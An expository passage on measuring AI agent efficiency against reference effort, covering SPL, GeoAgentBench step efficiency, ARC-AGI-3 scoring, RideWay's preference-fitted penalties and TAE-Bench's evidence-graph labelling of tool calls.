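Reference effort is an estimate of how many calls or turns a task needs. If an evaluator scores a run against this estimate, adding another agent to the comparison doesn't change the run's score, as it can with Execution Quality. The idea comes from robot navigation, where a computer can calculate the shortest path from a map.

### Success weighted by Path Length

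A robot looking for a room can go straight there or wander through half the building first. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended a single measure that covers both whether the robot arrives and how far it travels. They called it Success weighted by Path Length (SPL). For $N$ attempts,

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{successes}} \frac{d}{\max(d,\,p)}$$

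where $d$ is the length of the shortest path and $p$ is the length of the path the robot took. The sum covers only the successful attempts, so a failed attempt counts as zero. A robot that succeeds half the time and always takes the shortest path has an SPL of 0.5. So does a robot that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. If a robot succeeds half the time and travels twice as far as necessary, its SPL is 0.25.

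SPL therefore gives no credit for a failed run. To succeed, the robot also has to signal that it has finished, because Anderson and colleagues didn't want to reward one that reached the goal by chance without recognising it. They expected 0.5 to be a good score in complex, unfamiliar buildings and suggested measuring people's SPL to calibrate each dataset.

A score well below 1 can be good because the robot doesn't have the map. *StopWatch* (2026), a paper on robots that search for objects, criticizes the shortest path as a reference because it assumes the robot already knows where the goal is. The paper therefore also reports a version of SPL that uses the path of an expert program that has to explore the same building. The expense example has the same problem. Run A needs only four calls because it immediately opens the receipt at the right file path, but an agent that doesn't know the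 path needs at least one more call to find it.

*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) criticises SPL for measuring only distance. The shortest path can be slower than a longer one with fewer tight turns, and a robot that pauses or turns on the spot loses no points. Counting calls or steps likewise ignores time. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, agents in two of the modes typically needed about as many steps as a person, but even the fastest configuration, which used one of these modes, took 3.7 times as long as a person.

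### Step efficiency in GeoAgentBench

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAgentBench*, apply almost the same formula to tool calls. Their 53 tasks require an agent to analyse geographic data and draw a map, using a library of 117 tools. In one task, the agent has to estimate temperatures across a city, average them for each census block and highlight the hottest ones. Experts reviewed a sequence of tool calls for each task, and the researchers checked that it reproduced the results of the original analysis. These reference solutions have 6.7 calls on average and 17 at most. The step efficiency of a completed task is

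$$\text{Eff} = \frac{N_{\text{ref}}}{\max(N_{\text{ref}},\,N_{\text{actual}})}$$

With a reference of four calls, Run A scores 1 and Run B scores 4/10, or 0.4. Yu and colleagues report both an average over tasks and a pooled figure. For these two runs, the average is 0.7 and the pooled figure is 8/14, or 0.57. The pooled figure gives more weight to long runs, as the pooled call success rate does.

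SPL counts a failed attempt as zero, but GeoAgentBench leaves failed tasks out of the average. An agent with no successes therefore has no score, as happened to Mistral-7B under a similar rule in *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025). An agent that does very poor work can also have high efficiency. Yu and colleagues tested seven models as Plan-and-Solve agents, which write a complete plan first and can't revise it after an error. Six had a step efficiency of 100% and the seventh 99%, but a judge model gave their maps average scores of 3.9 or less out of 100. With ReAct, which lets the agent respond to errors, the best model's maps scored 78.1 and its efficiency was 82.4%. Either very few of the Plan-and-Solve runs counted as completed, or runs could count as completed with a bad map. In either case, a perfect efficiency score is no evidence of good tool use.

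Other benchmarks use variations on this ratio. *RS-Claw* (2026), which tests agents on satellite images, divides the agent's calls by the reference, so Run B would score 2.5, and lower scores are better. *FinTrace* (2026) compares turns instead of calls and adds a separate score for exact duplicates. Run B would get 0.7 on the duplicate score because three of its ten calls, including the justified retry after the timeout, repeat an earlier one.

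*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) also leaves the ratio uncapped and averages it over successful runs of web agents. OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference, while the other agents took about as many as the reference. But those agents tended to commit to one approach and get stuck in dead ends. The ratio excludes these failed runs, which may make the agents look more efficient than they are.

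### Where the reference comes from

A tool-using agent has no map from which to calculate the shortest path, so the evaluator needs another source for the reference. The choice can change a score considerably. In this table, the reference counts for the expense task are invented:

| Source of the reference | Calls | Run B's step efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Median of three people, who needed 4, 6 and 7 calls | 6 | 0.60 |
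| A written solution | 4 | 0.40 |
| The shortest successful run, in which the agent guessed the policy limit correctly | 3 | 0.30 |
| A judge model's estimate, which includes a final check of the claim | 5 | 0.50 |

A human reference shows that someone can complete the task with that much effort, but collecting one takes a lot of work. For *OSWorld-Human* (2025), researchers wrote and cross-checked action sequences for all 369 tasks of OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. Human and agent steps also aren't always equivalent. With one type of control software, Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2% of ComponentBench tasks, but only 56.1% within the human step count. Even the 56.1% is generous to the model, because one step in that software can contain up to four actions.

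A written solution is easier to obtain, since many benchmarks already have one to check the agent's work. Its length depends partly on how finely the designers divided the tools. Yu and colleagues deliberately broke broad steps such as "merge" into small operations, and the same analysis would have a lower reference count with broader tools. The solution also follows only one route, so an agent that can write a script to do three of the steps at once can finish in fewer calls without skipping anything.

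The evaluator can avoid both kinds of manual work by using the shortest successful run from a collection as the reference. But scores then depend partly on other agents again, because a new agent with a shorter run lowers everyone else's score. The shortest run may also be a lucky one. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of skipping the policy query and guessing the limit correctly. In 20 runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds this way, and that run then becomes the reference for agents that looked up the policy.

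**Models.** *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting work, used a model to estimate how many calls its tasks need. For 20 of the 172 workflows, a Claude agent attempted the task and logged its calls, and a second session compared the output with the correct answer. When the output was wrong, the researchers accounted for this in the final count. Because the estimate is based on one agent's runs, the reference includes any unnecessary calls that agent made.

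A model may be unreliable at judging which calls are necessary. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested whether models can tell when they need a tool and found that they often can't. Several models used a calculator on nearly every arithmetic problem, including ones they could solve without it. This evidence is indirect, because a judge reading a finished run has more information than an agent deciding what to do next.

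An artificial task can have a known minimum number of calls, but nobody can calculate one for most real tasks. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) has tasks in which tools depend on each other's results, and it reports the smallest number of calls that can solve them. The models tested averaged between 13 and 25 calls at difficulty level 5 and between 101 and 214 at level 20.

For this reason, *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, uses no reference and instead divides each task's score by the number of steps. This can favour an agent that stops early. An agent that earns 20% of the points in 4 steps scores 5 points per step, while one that earns 100% in 30 steps scores 3.3. The result also depends on whether steps are counted as actions or model calls, because GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 actions per model call and Claude Opus 4.6 always issued one.

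### Agents that beat the reference

If the reference isn't the minimum, an agent can use fewer calls than it does. GeoAgentBench gives such an agent a score of 1, the same as an agent that matches the reference. This avoids rewarding agents for skipping necessary work, but it hides real improvements.

The ARC Prize Foundation chose a compromise for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small games that come without instructions. Ten people try each game. The reference $h$ for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula that the official scoring software uses for an agent that completes the level in $a$ actions:

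$$S = \min\left(1.15,\;\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Squaring the ratio makes the penalty steeper. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the reference gets 25% instead of 50%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The 115% limit gives some credit for beating people but keeps a single level from dominating the average, for example if an agent finds a trick that completes a 20-action level in two actions, a ratio of 10.

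When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1% on its private games. By November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) described an agent that completed 143 of the 183 levels in the public games, which are easier. On completed levels, its median number of actions was 0.77 times the human reference, and 62% of these levels received the maximum score. An agent reaches this maximum with about 93% of the human count, so halving its actions from there would not raise its score. VISTA therefore also reports total actions.

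ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game, not reasoning or the use of other tools. The agent that beat the human reference wrote search programs in Python and then carried out several moves at once. The move count therefore leaves out some of the agent's work, just as the simulated calls in MCP-Cosmos go uncounted.

### RideWay: penalties based on human preferences

The designers of all these measures decided how heavily to penalise extra effort. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimated the penalties from people's judgments. The researchers, who work at the ride-hailing company Didi, built a benchmark of 58 tasks in Chinese in which an agent arranges rides for a user. In one task, the user wants to run an errand with three stops and then go to the airport. The agent has 26 tools for finding addresses, estimating travel times, making bookings and similar jobs.

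GPT-4.1 plays the user, and three other models judge whether the agent succeeded. Each judge evaluates a run three times and takes the majority verdict, and the run passes if at least two judges pass it. A person relabelled 75 runs without seeing these verdicts and agreed with the judges' overall verdict on 90.7% of them.

Han and colleagues count tool calls separately from turns, which are messages from the agent to the user. Extra turns take up the user's time, while extra calls happen in the background. To set the reference for each task, three people took the agent's place, with the same tools and simulated user. The reference is the median of their counts, which averages 7.5 calls and 9.1 turns across the tasks. The highest and lowest call counts for a task differed by about two on average, but on one task the three people needed 16, 19 and 24 calls.

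For a run with $c$ calls or turns and a reference of $f$, the excess is

$$e = \max(0,\;c-f)$$

The score, called Efficiency Utility, is

$$U = \text{success}\times 0.8838^{\,e_{\text{calls}}}\times 0.7829^{\,e_{\text{turns}}}$$

A failed run scores 0, and a successful run with no excess calls or turns scores 1. Each excess call lowers the current score by about 12%, and each excess turn lowers it by about 22%.

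In one run, the user wanted a ride to a McDonald's. The agent searched five times with wrong guesses at the location before using the destination it had been given. The run had 18 excess calls and a $U$ of 0.11. In another run, the user twice told the agent to handle things, but the agent asked about the same address three times. That run had one excess call, seven excess turns, and a $U$ of 0.16.

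Run B has six excess calls and no excess turns, so its score is $0.8838^6$, or about 0.48. This score is only illustrative, because the penalties come from ride-hailing and may not suit expense claims. $U$ depends on the number of excess calls, whereas step efficiency depends on their proportion. For example, a run with 26 calls and a reference of 20 also has six excess calls and a $U$ of 0.48, but its step efficiency is 0.77, compared with 0.4 for Run B.

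#### How the penalties were fitted

Han and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale. It can estimate the strength of chess players, for instance, from who beat whom. Each player has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is the first player's strength divided by the sum of the two. In RideWay, the "players" are successful runs, their strength is $U$, and a run "wins" if a person considers it more efficient:

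$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{U_i}{U_i+U_j}, \qquad U = e^{-(a\,e_{\text{calls}}+b\,e_{\text{turns}})}$$

Two runs with the same $U$ each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The model predicts that people would prefer Run A to Run B in 1/(1 + 0.48), or 68%, of comparisons.

The unknowns are $a$ and $b$, the penalties for one excess call and one excess turn. Han and colleagues collected 320 votes on pairs of runs from 44 of the tasks. Both runs in a pair had completed the same task, so annotators did not have to weigh efficiency against success. They read the full transcripts without seeing the counts or the names of the LLMs, and chose the run with fewer avoidable detours or declared a tie. Han and colleagues then fitted $a$ and $b$ so that the model's predictions best matched these votes, counting a tie as half a win for each run.

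The results were $a = 0.1235$ and $b = 0.2448$, which give the factors $e^{-a} = 0.8838$ and $e^{-b} = 0.7829$. An excess turn therefore carries about twice the penalty of an excess call. This ratio is quite uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.40 to 2.96.

#### How well the score predicts preferences

To test the score, Han and colleagues collected 80 more votes on the other 14 tasks. In 75 of these pairs, the annotator preferred one run.

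| Difference between the two runs | Pairs | Preferences that $U$ predicted |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 excess turns | 41 | 100.0% |
| 1 to 3 excess turns | 12 | 58.3% |
| Only tool calls | 22 | 50.0% |
| All pairs | 75 | 78.7% |

$U$ predicted 90.6% of preferences when the number of turns differed, because of the pairs with a large difference. When only the number of tool calls differed, it did no better than chance. Annotators preferred the run with fewer calls in 11 pairs and the run with more calls in the other 11.

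The fitted weights made little difference. Adding excess calls and excess turns without weights predicts 58 of the preferences (77.3%), compared with 59 using the fitted weights. Excess turns alone predict 49 of the 53 pairs in which turns differ, one more than $U$ does, so the penalty for tool calls did not improve the predictions on these held-out pairs.

Call counts were more useful in another test. An annotator sorted eight successful runs of each of ten tasks into four levels of efficiency. Agreement with these levels averaged 0.41 for excess calls alone and 0.49 for $U$, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

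The even split on pairs that differ only in calls could mean that the annotators were guessing, so Han and colleagues had a second person label 23 such pairs without seeing the first person's answers. The two people agreed on 78.3% of the pairs, while $U$ agreed with one of them on 52.2% and with the other on 60.9%, so people evidently see a difference between these runs that the counts don't capture.

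In the 11 pairs where the annotator preferred the run with more calls, Han and colleagues found that the extra calls mainly verified something or preserved the user's wishes. In one task, the user wanted a male driver and a smoke-free car, then changed the pickup time. The run with 5 calls lost these preferences, while the run with 10 calls applied them again to both bookings. In another task, the agent had to plan a sightseeing tour, and the annotator preferred a run with 28 calls to one with 20. Of the 28 calls, 18 checked travel times between stops before the agent settled on a route. A formula that only counts calls penalises these checks as if they were useless searches.

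These results come from a small study of one service in one language. Most pairs have a vote from only one main annotator, and only 22 held-out pairs isolate the effect of tool calls. The annotators were employees or interns judging transcripts, not customers waiting for a ride. The two-to-one ratio may be quite different for a coding agent that works alone for an hour, where the user sees few messages but pays for every call.

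#### What the score changes in the ranking

Han and colleagues ran 24 models three times on each task, all without extended reasoning. MiMo v2.5 Pro had the highest success rate across all 58 tasks, 87.4%, but ranked tenth on $U$, a ranking that uses only the 14 held-out tasks. Han and colleagues present this as the clearest case of a successful agent that places a high burden on users. On those 14 tasks, however, MiMo succeeded in 78.6% of runs and tied with three other models for seventh to tenth place in success rate, so its rank on $U$ is about what its success rate on the same tasks would suggest.

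GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both succeeded in 88.1% of runs on the 14 tasks. In successful runs, GPT-5.5 had an average $U$ of 0.80 and Opus 4.6 had an average of 0.69, so Opus 4.6 used more excess calls or turns for the same success rate. This difference is uncertain because there are so few tasks. Across all 24 models, success rate and $U$ on these tasks have a correlation of 0.96, mostly because every failed run has a $U$ of zero.

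The difference between agents and people is clearer in individual runs. Of the 496 successful agent runs in the preference sets, 28.8% had no excess calls, 34.3% had no excess turns, and 10.3% had no excess of either kind. The reference is the median of three people, so at most one of them can have exceeded it on any task. This means at most a third of the human runs had excess calls, compared with 71.2% of these agent runs. The share for agents in general may be lower, because Han and colleagues selected pairs partly for their contrast in calls and turns.

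Excess calls can also accompany better results. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests whether agents can identify what a person is referring to in a conversation. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate agent, but it made 6.27 excess calls per solved example. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 made 0.25 and was slightly less accurate, apparently because it explored less. Gemini kept finding correct targets late in its runs, after several other agents had stopped making progress.

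## Judging each call by what it contributed

Han and colleagues point out in RideWay that a raw count of calls can't show whether an extra call protected the user's goal or wasted effort. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to look at what each call found.

*Beyond Task Success*, published in November 2026, introduces TAE-Bench, a benchmark for this purpose. Its designers list in advance the facts and intermediate results that may matter for a task, and software then checks which call in a run first produced each one. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both reach the right answer. Sol makes three calls and DeepSeek makes fifteen, but in each run only two calls produce new evidence.

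### Tasks and evidence graphs

TAE-Bench has 191 tasks, 106 written for it and 85 taken from existing benchmarks. In the 148 routine tasks, the agent follows rules it is given, for example by applying a reimbursement policy to receipts. In the 43 strategy tasks, it also has to work out something unstated, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours recorded in a spreadsheet. A program checks the final result and gives no partial credit.

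All 27 models use the same harness, the open-source coding client OpenCode with its own tools switched off. Every file access, calculation or search therefore goes through one MCP service, which has 27 tools for tasks such as reading documents, recognising text in images, transcribing audio and running Python code. The researchers also count calls that the harness rejects before they reach the service, so a strict harness doesn't reduce the number of mistakes recorded.

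Each task has an evidence graph. Its nodes are claims that may matter for the task, such as a fact in the material, a rule, an intermediate result or a required state of a file. Each node has a check, a small program that inspects a call's output or the state of the files and tests whether the call has established the claim. Support relations between nodes show which claims help justify others.

In a receipt audit, for example, one node is the receipt for claim C04 and another is the policy's rule on alcohol. Both support a third node, the classification of C04 as alcohol. The check for the receipt passes if the agent has extracted the text or viewed the original image, so the graph doesn't require a particular tool. The check for the classification looks for "C04" and "ALCOHOL" together.

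To build the graphs, three people solved each task independently, which produced 573 solutions. The team pooled the claims from these solutions, traced each one to its source, merged duplicates and split compound claims. They then worked backward from the required result to fill gaps. AI helped implement the checks, but people decided which claims to include and reviewed every graph. The graphs contain 11,846 nodes and 25,738 support relations, or about 62 nodes and 135 relations per task.

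A run doesn't need to match every node. If a task asks only for a total, an agent can add up all the receipts at once and skip the subtotals that another solution used.

### How the algorithm labels a call

The algorithm gives each call one of four labels:

1. If the call failed, its label is Error.
2. If the same tool has already succeeded with the same arguments earlier in the run, the label is Repeat.
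3. Otherwise, the algorithm runs the checks of all nodes that the run has not yet matched. If at least one passes, the call is Effective.
4. After the run, the algorithm looks for successful calls that prepared for an Effective call and labels these Effective too. It continues backward until it finds no more.
5. Any call left over is Redundant.

The rule for Repeats compares a call only with earlier successful calls, so if a query times out and the agent sends it again, the second attempt is not a Repeat and can earn credit for what it finds. The rule for Redundant calls also catches many silent failures, because useless content usually matches no node.

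A preparatory call counts as Effective only if the log shows that the agent used its result. The algorithm recognises three cases: the agent writes a file and later uses it, creates a folder and later uses it, or discovers a file or folder name that it didn't know and later uses that name. For example, if an agent writes a script, runs it and then reads the output file, which contains a new fact, all three calls are Effective. If the agent never runs the script, the call that wrote it is Redundant.

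The support relations do not affect how calls are labelled. They record why the reviewers included a claim, but a call can match a node before the run has matched the nodes that support it. A script that prints a correct guess could, in principle, earn credit for a conclusion the agent had no evidence for.

Ye and colleagues used a judge model to label each call as removable or not. TAE-Bench puts most of the human judgment into the graph beforehand and then assigns labels by fixed rules, so anyone with the graph and the full log of a run can reproduce the labels.

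### The effective interaction rate

Let $U_i$ be the number of Effective calls in run $i$ and $N_i$ the number of attempted calls. The effective interaction rate (EIR) of a model is the average share of Effective calls over its set of successful runs $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\text{EIR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}}\frac{U_i}{N_i}$$

All four of Run A's calls in the expense example are Effective, so its EIR is 1. These are the labels for Run B:

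| Call | What happened | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the claim | Effective | New fact |
| 2 | Tried a wrong path | Error | Failed |
| 3 | Listed the folder | Effective | Revealed the file name used in call 4 |
| 4 | Opened the receipt | Effective | New fact |
| 5 | Opened the receipt again | Repeat | Same as call 4 |
| 6 | Queried the policy | Error | Timed out |
| 7 | Sent the query again | Effective | New fact, and call 6 had failed |
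| 8 | Searched the web | Redundant | Found nothing that matters |
| 9 | Calculated the amount | Effective | New result |
| 10 | Opened the claim again | Repeat | Same as call 1 |

Five of the ten calls are Effective, so Run B's EIR is 0.5. Listing the folder counts as useful work, although Run A didn't need it. Run B's step efficiency, which divides a reference of four calls by the number of calls made, was 0.4.

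An Effective call must have succeeded, so a run's EIR can't exceed its call success rate. The difference between the two is the share of calls that succeeded without contributing. For Run B, this is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 (calls 5, 8 and 10). Removing those three calls lowers Run B's call success rate from 80% to 71% but raises its EIR from 50% to 71%. Leaving out calls that succeed without contributing therefore improves an agent's EIR but not its call success rate. EIR also doesn't depend on which other agents are in the comparison, unlike Execution Quality.

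But a run can have a perfect EIR and still use many calls. Suppose the agent in Run B had replaced call 7 with five narrower queries, each returning a different rule with its own node. The run would have nine Effective calls out of 14, and its EIR would rise from 50% to 64%, even though the agent took four more calls to learn the same things.

Four models successfully completed an audit of 32 receipts. GPT-6.1 Sol combined the receipts into four sheets and needed 14 calls, while GPT-6.1 Terra ran text recognition on each receipt separately and needed 50. Each of Terra's 32 text-recognition calls could earn credit because it could reveal a new receipt. *Beyond Task Success* therefore recommends reading EIR together with the number of calls.

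### Results for 27 models

Each model attempted each task once, for a total of 5,157 runs. The table shows six of the models. EIR covers only successful runs, while the average call and token counts also include failed runs.

| Model | Strategy tasks solved | EIR | Calls | Tokens | Routine tasks solved | EIR | Calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 26.2 | 0.93M | 93.2% | 81.8% | 14.7 | 0.33M |
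| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 65.1% | 33.9% | 62.4 | 4.85M | 90.5% | 50.7% | 32.9 | 0.83M |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.5% | 50.2% | 24.8 | 0.79M | 93.2% | 72.1% | 18.6 | 0.22M |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.5% | 46.2% | 34.2 | 2.46M | 87.8% | 75.6% | 17.8 | 0.74M |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.2% | 60.6% | 23.9 | 0.81M | 93.2% | 79.9% | 14.9 | 0.28M |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.9% | 22.3% | 92.7 | 12.58M | 81.1% | 37.1% | 50.8 | 2.86M |

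Judged by success alone, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro tied for first, each solving 28 of the 43 strategy tasks. But Astra averaged 26.2 calls with an EIR of 52.4%, while Kimi averaged 62.4 calls with an EIR of 33.9%.

Two runs that the researchers chose as illustrations suggest why Kimi makes more calls. In one, it used eight calls for work that Astra did in one Python call, because it inspected and checked the intermediate steps. In the other, it kept refining its measurements of a plot after it had printed every value it needed. Kimi answered correctly in both runs.

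All 27 models had a lower EIR on strategy tasks than on routine ones. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the highest EIR on strategy tasks, got no credit for about four in ten calls in its successful runs. This is partly because an agent that has to find an unstated pattern can't know in advance which attempts will help. A lower EIR on a harder task therefore doesn't necessarily mean worse tool use.

### Comparing models on tasks that both solved

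A model's EIR is an average over its successful runs, so it depends on which tasks the model solves. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a higher EIR than Claude Opus 5.5 on strategy tasks (54.6% compared with 46.2%), but Sonnet solved 18 of them and Opus solved 26, so Opus's average includes at least eight tasks that Sonnet failed. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro solved three strategy tasks, so its EIR of 33.0% is an average of three runs.

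The 27 models had only 18 solved tasks in common, so the researchers compared models in pairs, on the tasks that both had solved. The EIR column shows the first model's value minus the second's, in percentage points.

| Models | Tasks both solved | Calls per task | Difference in EIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra | 158 | 15.2 and 18.9 | +8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95 | 14.4 and 21.6 | +10.7 |
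| Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 105 | 16.4 and 36.0 | +28.9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro and Kimi-K3 | 127 | 27.0 and 29.7 | −2.6 |

The two Gemini models differ the most. The older model made more than twice as many calls on the same 105 tasks, with the same final result.

Kimi-K3.1-Pro made fewer calls than its predecessor but had a slightly lower EIR. This can happen when an agent does the same useful work in fewer calls but makes just as many wasted ones. If the agent in Run B had opened the claim and the receipt with a single call, four of its nine calls would have been Effective, and its EIR would have dropped from 50% to 44%.

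More capable models tend to use their calls better. *Beyond Task Success* compares 22 pairs of models, each pair from the same company and at least five points apart in overall success rate. On tasks both models solved, the more successful one made fewer calls in 19 pairs and had the higher EIR in 19. Many pairs share a model, so the 22 comparisons aren't independent.

Comparing two models only on tasks they both solved favors easy tasks, which both are more likely to solve. Of the 127 tasks that both Kimi models solved, 114 were routine. The results therefore provide little evidence about strategy tasks, where both EIR and success are lowest.

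### What the saved calls were

The researchers broke down the difference in calls by label for two pairs of models. MiMo-V2.6-Pro made 4.6 fewer calls per task than MiMo-V2.6-Flash on the 102 tasks they shared, and Qwen3.8-Max made 9.1 fewer per task than Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 on 117 shared tasks.

| Label | MiMo Pro's saving | Qwen's saving |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| Repeat or Error | 7.7% | 0.9% |
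| Effective | 10.0% | 15.5% |

In each pair, the model that made fewer calls mainly avoided those that worked normally but produced no new evidence. Exact repeats and errors made up very little of the difference, so checking for identical calls or counting failures would have missed most of it.

Call success rate could even favour the less economical model. A model that makes fewer calls than another has the higher call success rate only if the failure rate among the calls it saved is higher than the other model's overall failure rate. Even if the entire "Repeat or Error" share of Qwen's saving consisted of errors, Qwen would have the higher call success rate only if fewer than 0.9% of Hunyuan's calls failed. GPT-5, the best model in MCP-Bench, had a failure rate of 1.3% there. Qwen could therefore easily have the lower call success rate, despite making nine fewer calls per task than Hunyuan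 and no more errors.

This is a problem for metrics built on call success, including PIPA's tool-efficiency score and half of Execution Quality. It is unclear how general the pattern is, because it comes from only two pairs, which the researchers selected. AgentLens found blind retries in almost half of passing coding runs, so repeats and errors may matter more in other settings.

### Rounds, calls and token use

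GPT-6 Astra makes fewer calls than GPT-6.1 Terra and has a higher EIR, but it uses more tokens because Terra issues many calls at once. On the 151 tasks that Astra, Terra and Sol all solved, Astra averaged 14.7 calls in 15.8 rounds, while Terra averaged 18.1 calls in 9.7 rounds. Astra has more rounds than calls because some rounds, such as the one that submits the answer, contain no counted calls.

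Each additional round makes the model reread its context. On the 158 tasks that Astra and Terra both solved, Astra reread about 321,000 cached tokens per task and Terra about 251,000. This gap accounts for the whole difference in their token totals, but it matters less for the bill because cached tokens are cheap. At the price quoted earlier for Sonnet 5.5, the extra 70,000 tokens would cost about 0.8 cents.

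To test whether this holds generally, the researchers fitted a line for each model that predicts the logarithm of a run's tokens from the logarithm of its rounds:

$$\log(1+Q) = a + b\,\log(1+J)$$

Here $Q$ is the number of tokens, $J$ is the number of rounds, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the model. They predicted each task's tokens from the other tasks, first using rounds and then using calls. The median $R^2$, which measures how much of the variation a prediction explains, was 0.935 for rounds and 0.790 for calls. Rounds were the better predictor for every model.

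The median value of $b$ was 1.67, which means that doubling the number of rounds multiplies the tokens by about $2^{1.67}$, or 3.2. This fits with resending the context each round, since $b$ would approach 2 if every round added the same amount of text to an initially empty context, and would be about 1 if the context never grew. Real runs fall in between because they start with instructions and tool descriptions that the harness resends each time. *TokenCast* (2026), which forecasts an agent's token use during a run, also includes this repeated input in its predictions.

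*E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in realistic product settings, similarly found that models that issued more calls per round usually finished in fewer rounds and used fewer tokens. These findings don't prove that forcing a model to issue more calls at once would help, because it might choose worse calls without seeing the earlier results. The audit of 32 receipts also shows that larger batches have limited effect. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needed 58 rounds and had already grouped its text-recognition calls into eight of them. Grouping those calls into two rounds would have saved only six rounds.

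### How long failed runs take

For every model in TAE-Bench, failed runs had more calls and more rounds than successful ones. For the median model, they took 2.08 times as many rounds. Because token use grows faster than the number of rounds, failed runs can account for most of a model's tokens. Kimi-K3 failed 31.4% of its tasks, and those runs used 77.0% of its tokens. EIR leaves out failed runs, so for Kimi-K3 it covers only the runs that used the other 23.0%.

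Part of this gap may come from task difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyzes 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. The paper also compares different agents' runs of the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. In that comparison, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps versus 39.6 for failed runs, and they were longer on 63% of the tasks.

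This second comparison is also confounded, since more capable agents may work more thoroughly. A cleaner test would run the same agent on the same task many times, but both TAE-Bench and the coding study have only one run per combination. Length alone is also a poor sign of trouble. On one Django task, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps and GPT-4 took 36. Claude made a single edit and verified it, while GPT-4 produced 28 syntax errors and failed.

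### Useful calls that earn no credit

A call that confirms what the agent already believes often produces no new evidence. Call 10 in Run B reopens the claim, which may be a sensible check before submitting the amount, but the algorithm labels it Repeat. The algorithm would do this even if the employee had changed the claim in the meantime, because it compares only the tool and the arguments and never runs the node checks on a Repeat.

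If an agent runs a test command, edits the program and then runs the same command again, the second run counts as a Repeat as long as the first executed normally, even though the program has changed. Ledger avoids this mistake by tracking the agent's edits.

This matters because coding agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation generally solved more tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção found a correlation of 0.50 across the 19 agents. There were exceptions, including one agent that solved 78% of the tasks with almost no validation.

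An evidence graph can also fail to credit calls that rule out wrong answers. In one TAE-Bench task, the agent had to identify the geometric mesh in an image and count the shortest paths across it. Kimi-K3.1-Pro built several candidate meshes, projected each one back onto the image and measured how well it fitted. The right one was off by a median of 2.0 pixels and two others by about 13. This was a good way to decide between them, but the graph credited only 8 of the run's 35 calls, and some of the other 27 were probably part of the same test. An evidence graph can include negative findings, such as the absence of a record in a given file, but only if its builders thought of them.

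A call can also get credit when the agent misuses its result, because the algorithm can detect that evidence appeared in the output but not that the agent understood it. In one failed run, the agent correctly measured the slope of a rock layer but reported the uphill direction instead of the downhill one the task asked for. Qwen3.8-Max printed a list that revealed an empty formula cell in a spreadsheet and then submitted the file unchanged.

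*AdaVDR* (2026), a paper on agents that research questions about videos, instead counts a call as necessary if it retrieves useful information that the model can't recover when the call is bypassed. By this test, 54.6% of calls on one benchmark were necessary before the researchers trained the model to be more selective. The test comes closer to measuring what difference a call made, but the result depends on the model, since one that already knows a fact doesn't need to look it up. Also, if two calls return the same fact and the evaluator bypasses them one at a time, neither would count as necessary, because the model can recover the fact from the other call. In that case, TAE-Bench credits whichever call came first.

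### How reliable the labels are

*Beyond Task Success* describes how to audit TAE-Bench's labels. Two reviewers read complete runs and label every call without seeing the algorithm's labels. Evaluators then calculate the share of useful calls that the algorithm missed and the share of useless calls that it credited. The paper accepts a miss rate of up to 10% and sets no limit for false credit. It reports no results from such an audit, so the labels' error rate is unknown.

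Before release, the researchers confirmed that each graph recognises the necessary calls in its own reference solution. This check can't show how the graph treats an approach its builders didn't consider. The references in AgentLens have the same weakness.

Only large labelling errors could explain some of the differences between models. Suppose Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro had the same true share of useful calls on strategy tasks, and the algorithm recognised all of Astra's. It would then have to miss about 35% of Kimi's useful calls to produce EIRs of 52.4% and 33.9%. This is possible, since Kimi seems to check its work more, but it is far above the 10% the designers would accept. Smaller gaps, such as the 2.6 points between the two Kimi models, could easily come from labelling errors.

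Human reviewers also disagree about some steps. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful. Two experts who labelled the same run agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could consult labels from three AI models, which may have increased their agreement. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without this help, its labels matched the original ones on 84.1% of the steps.

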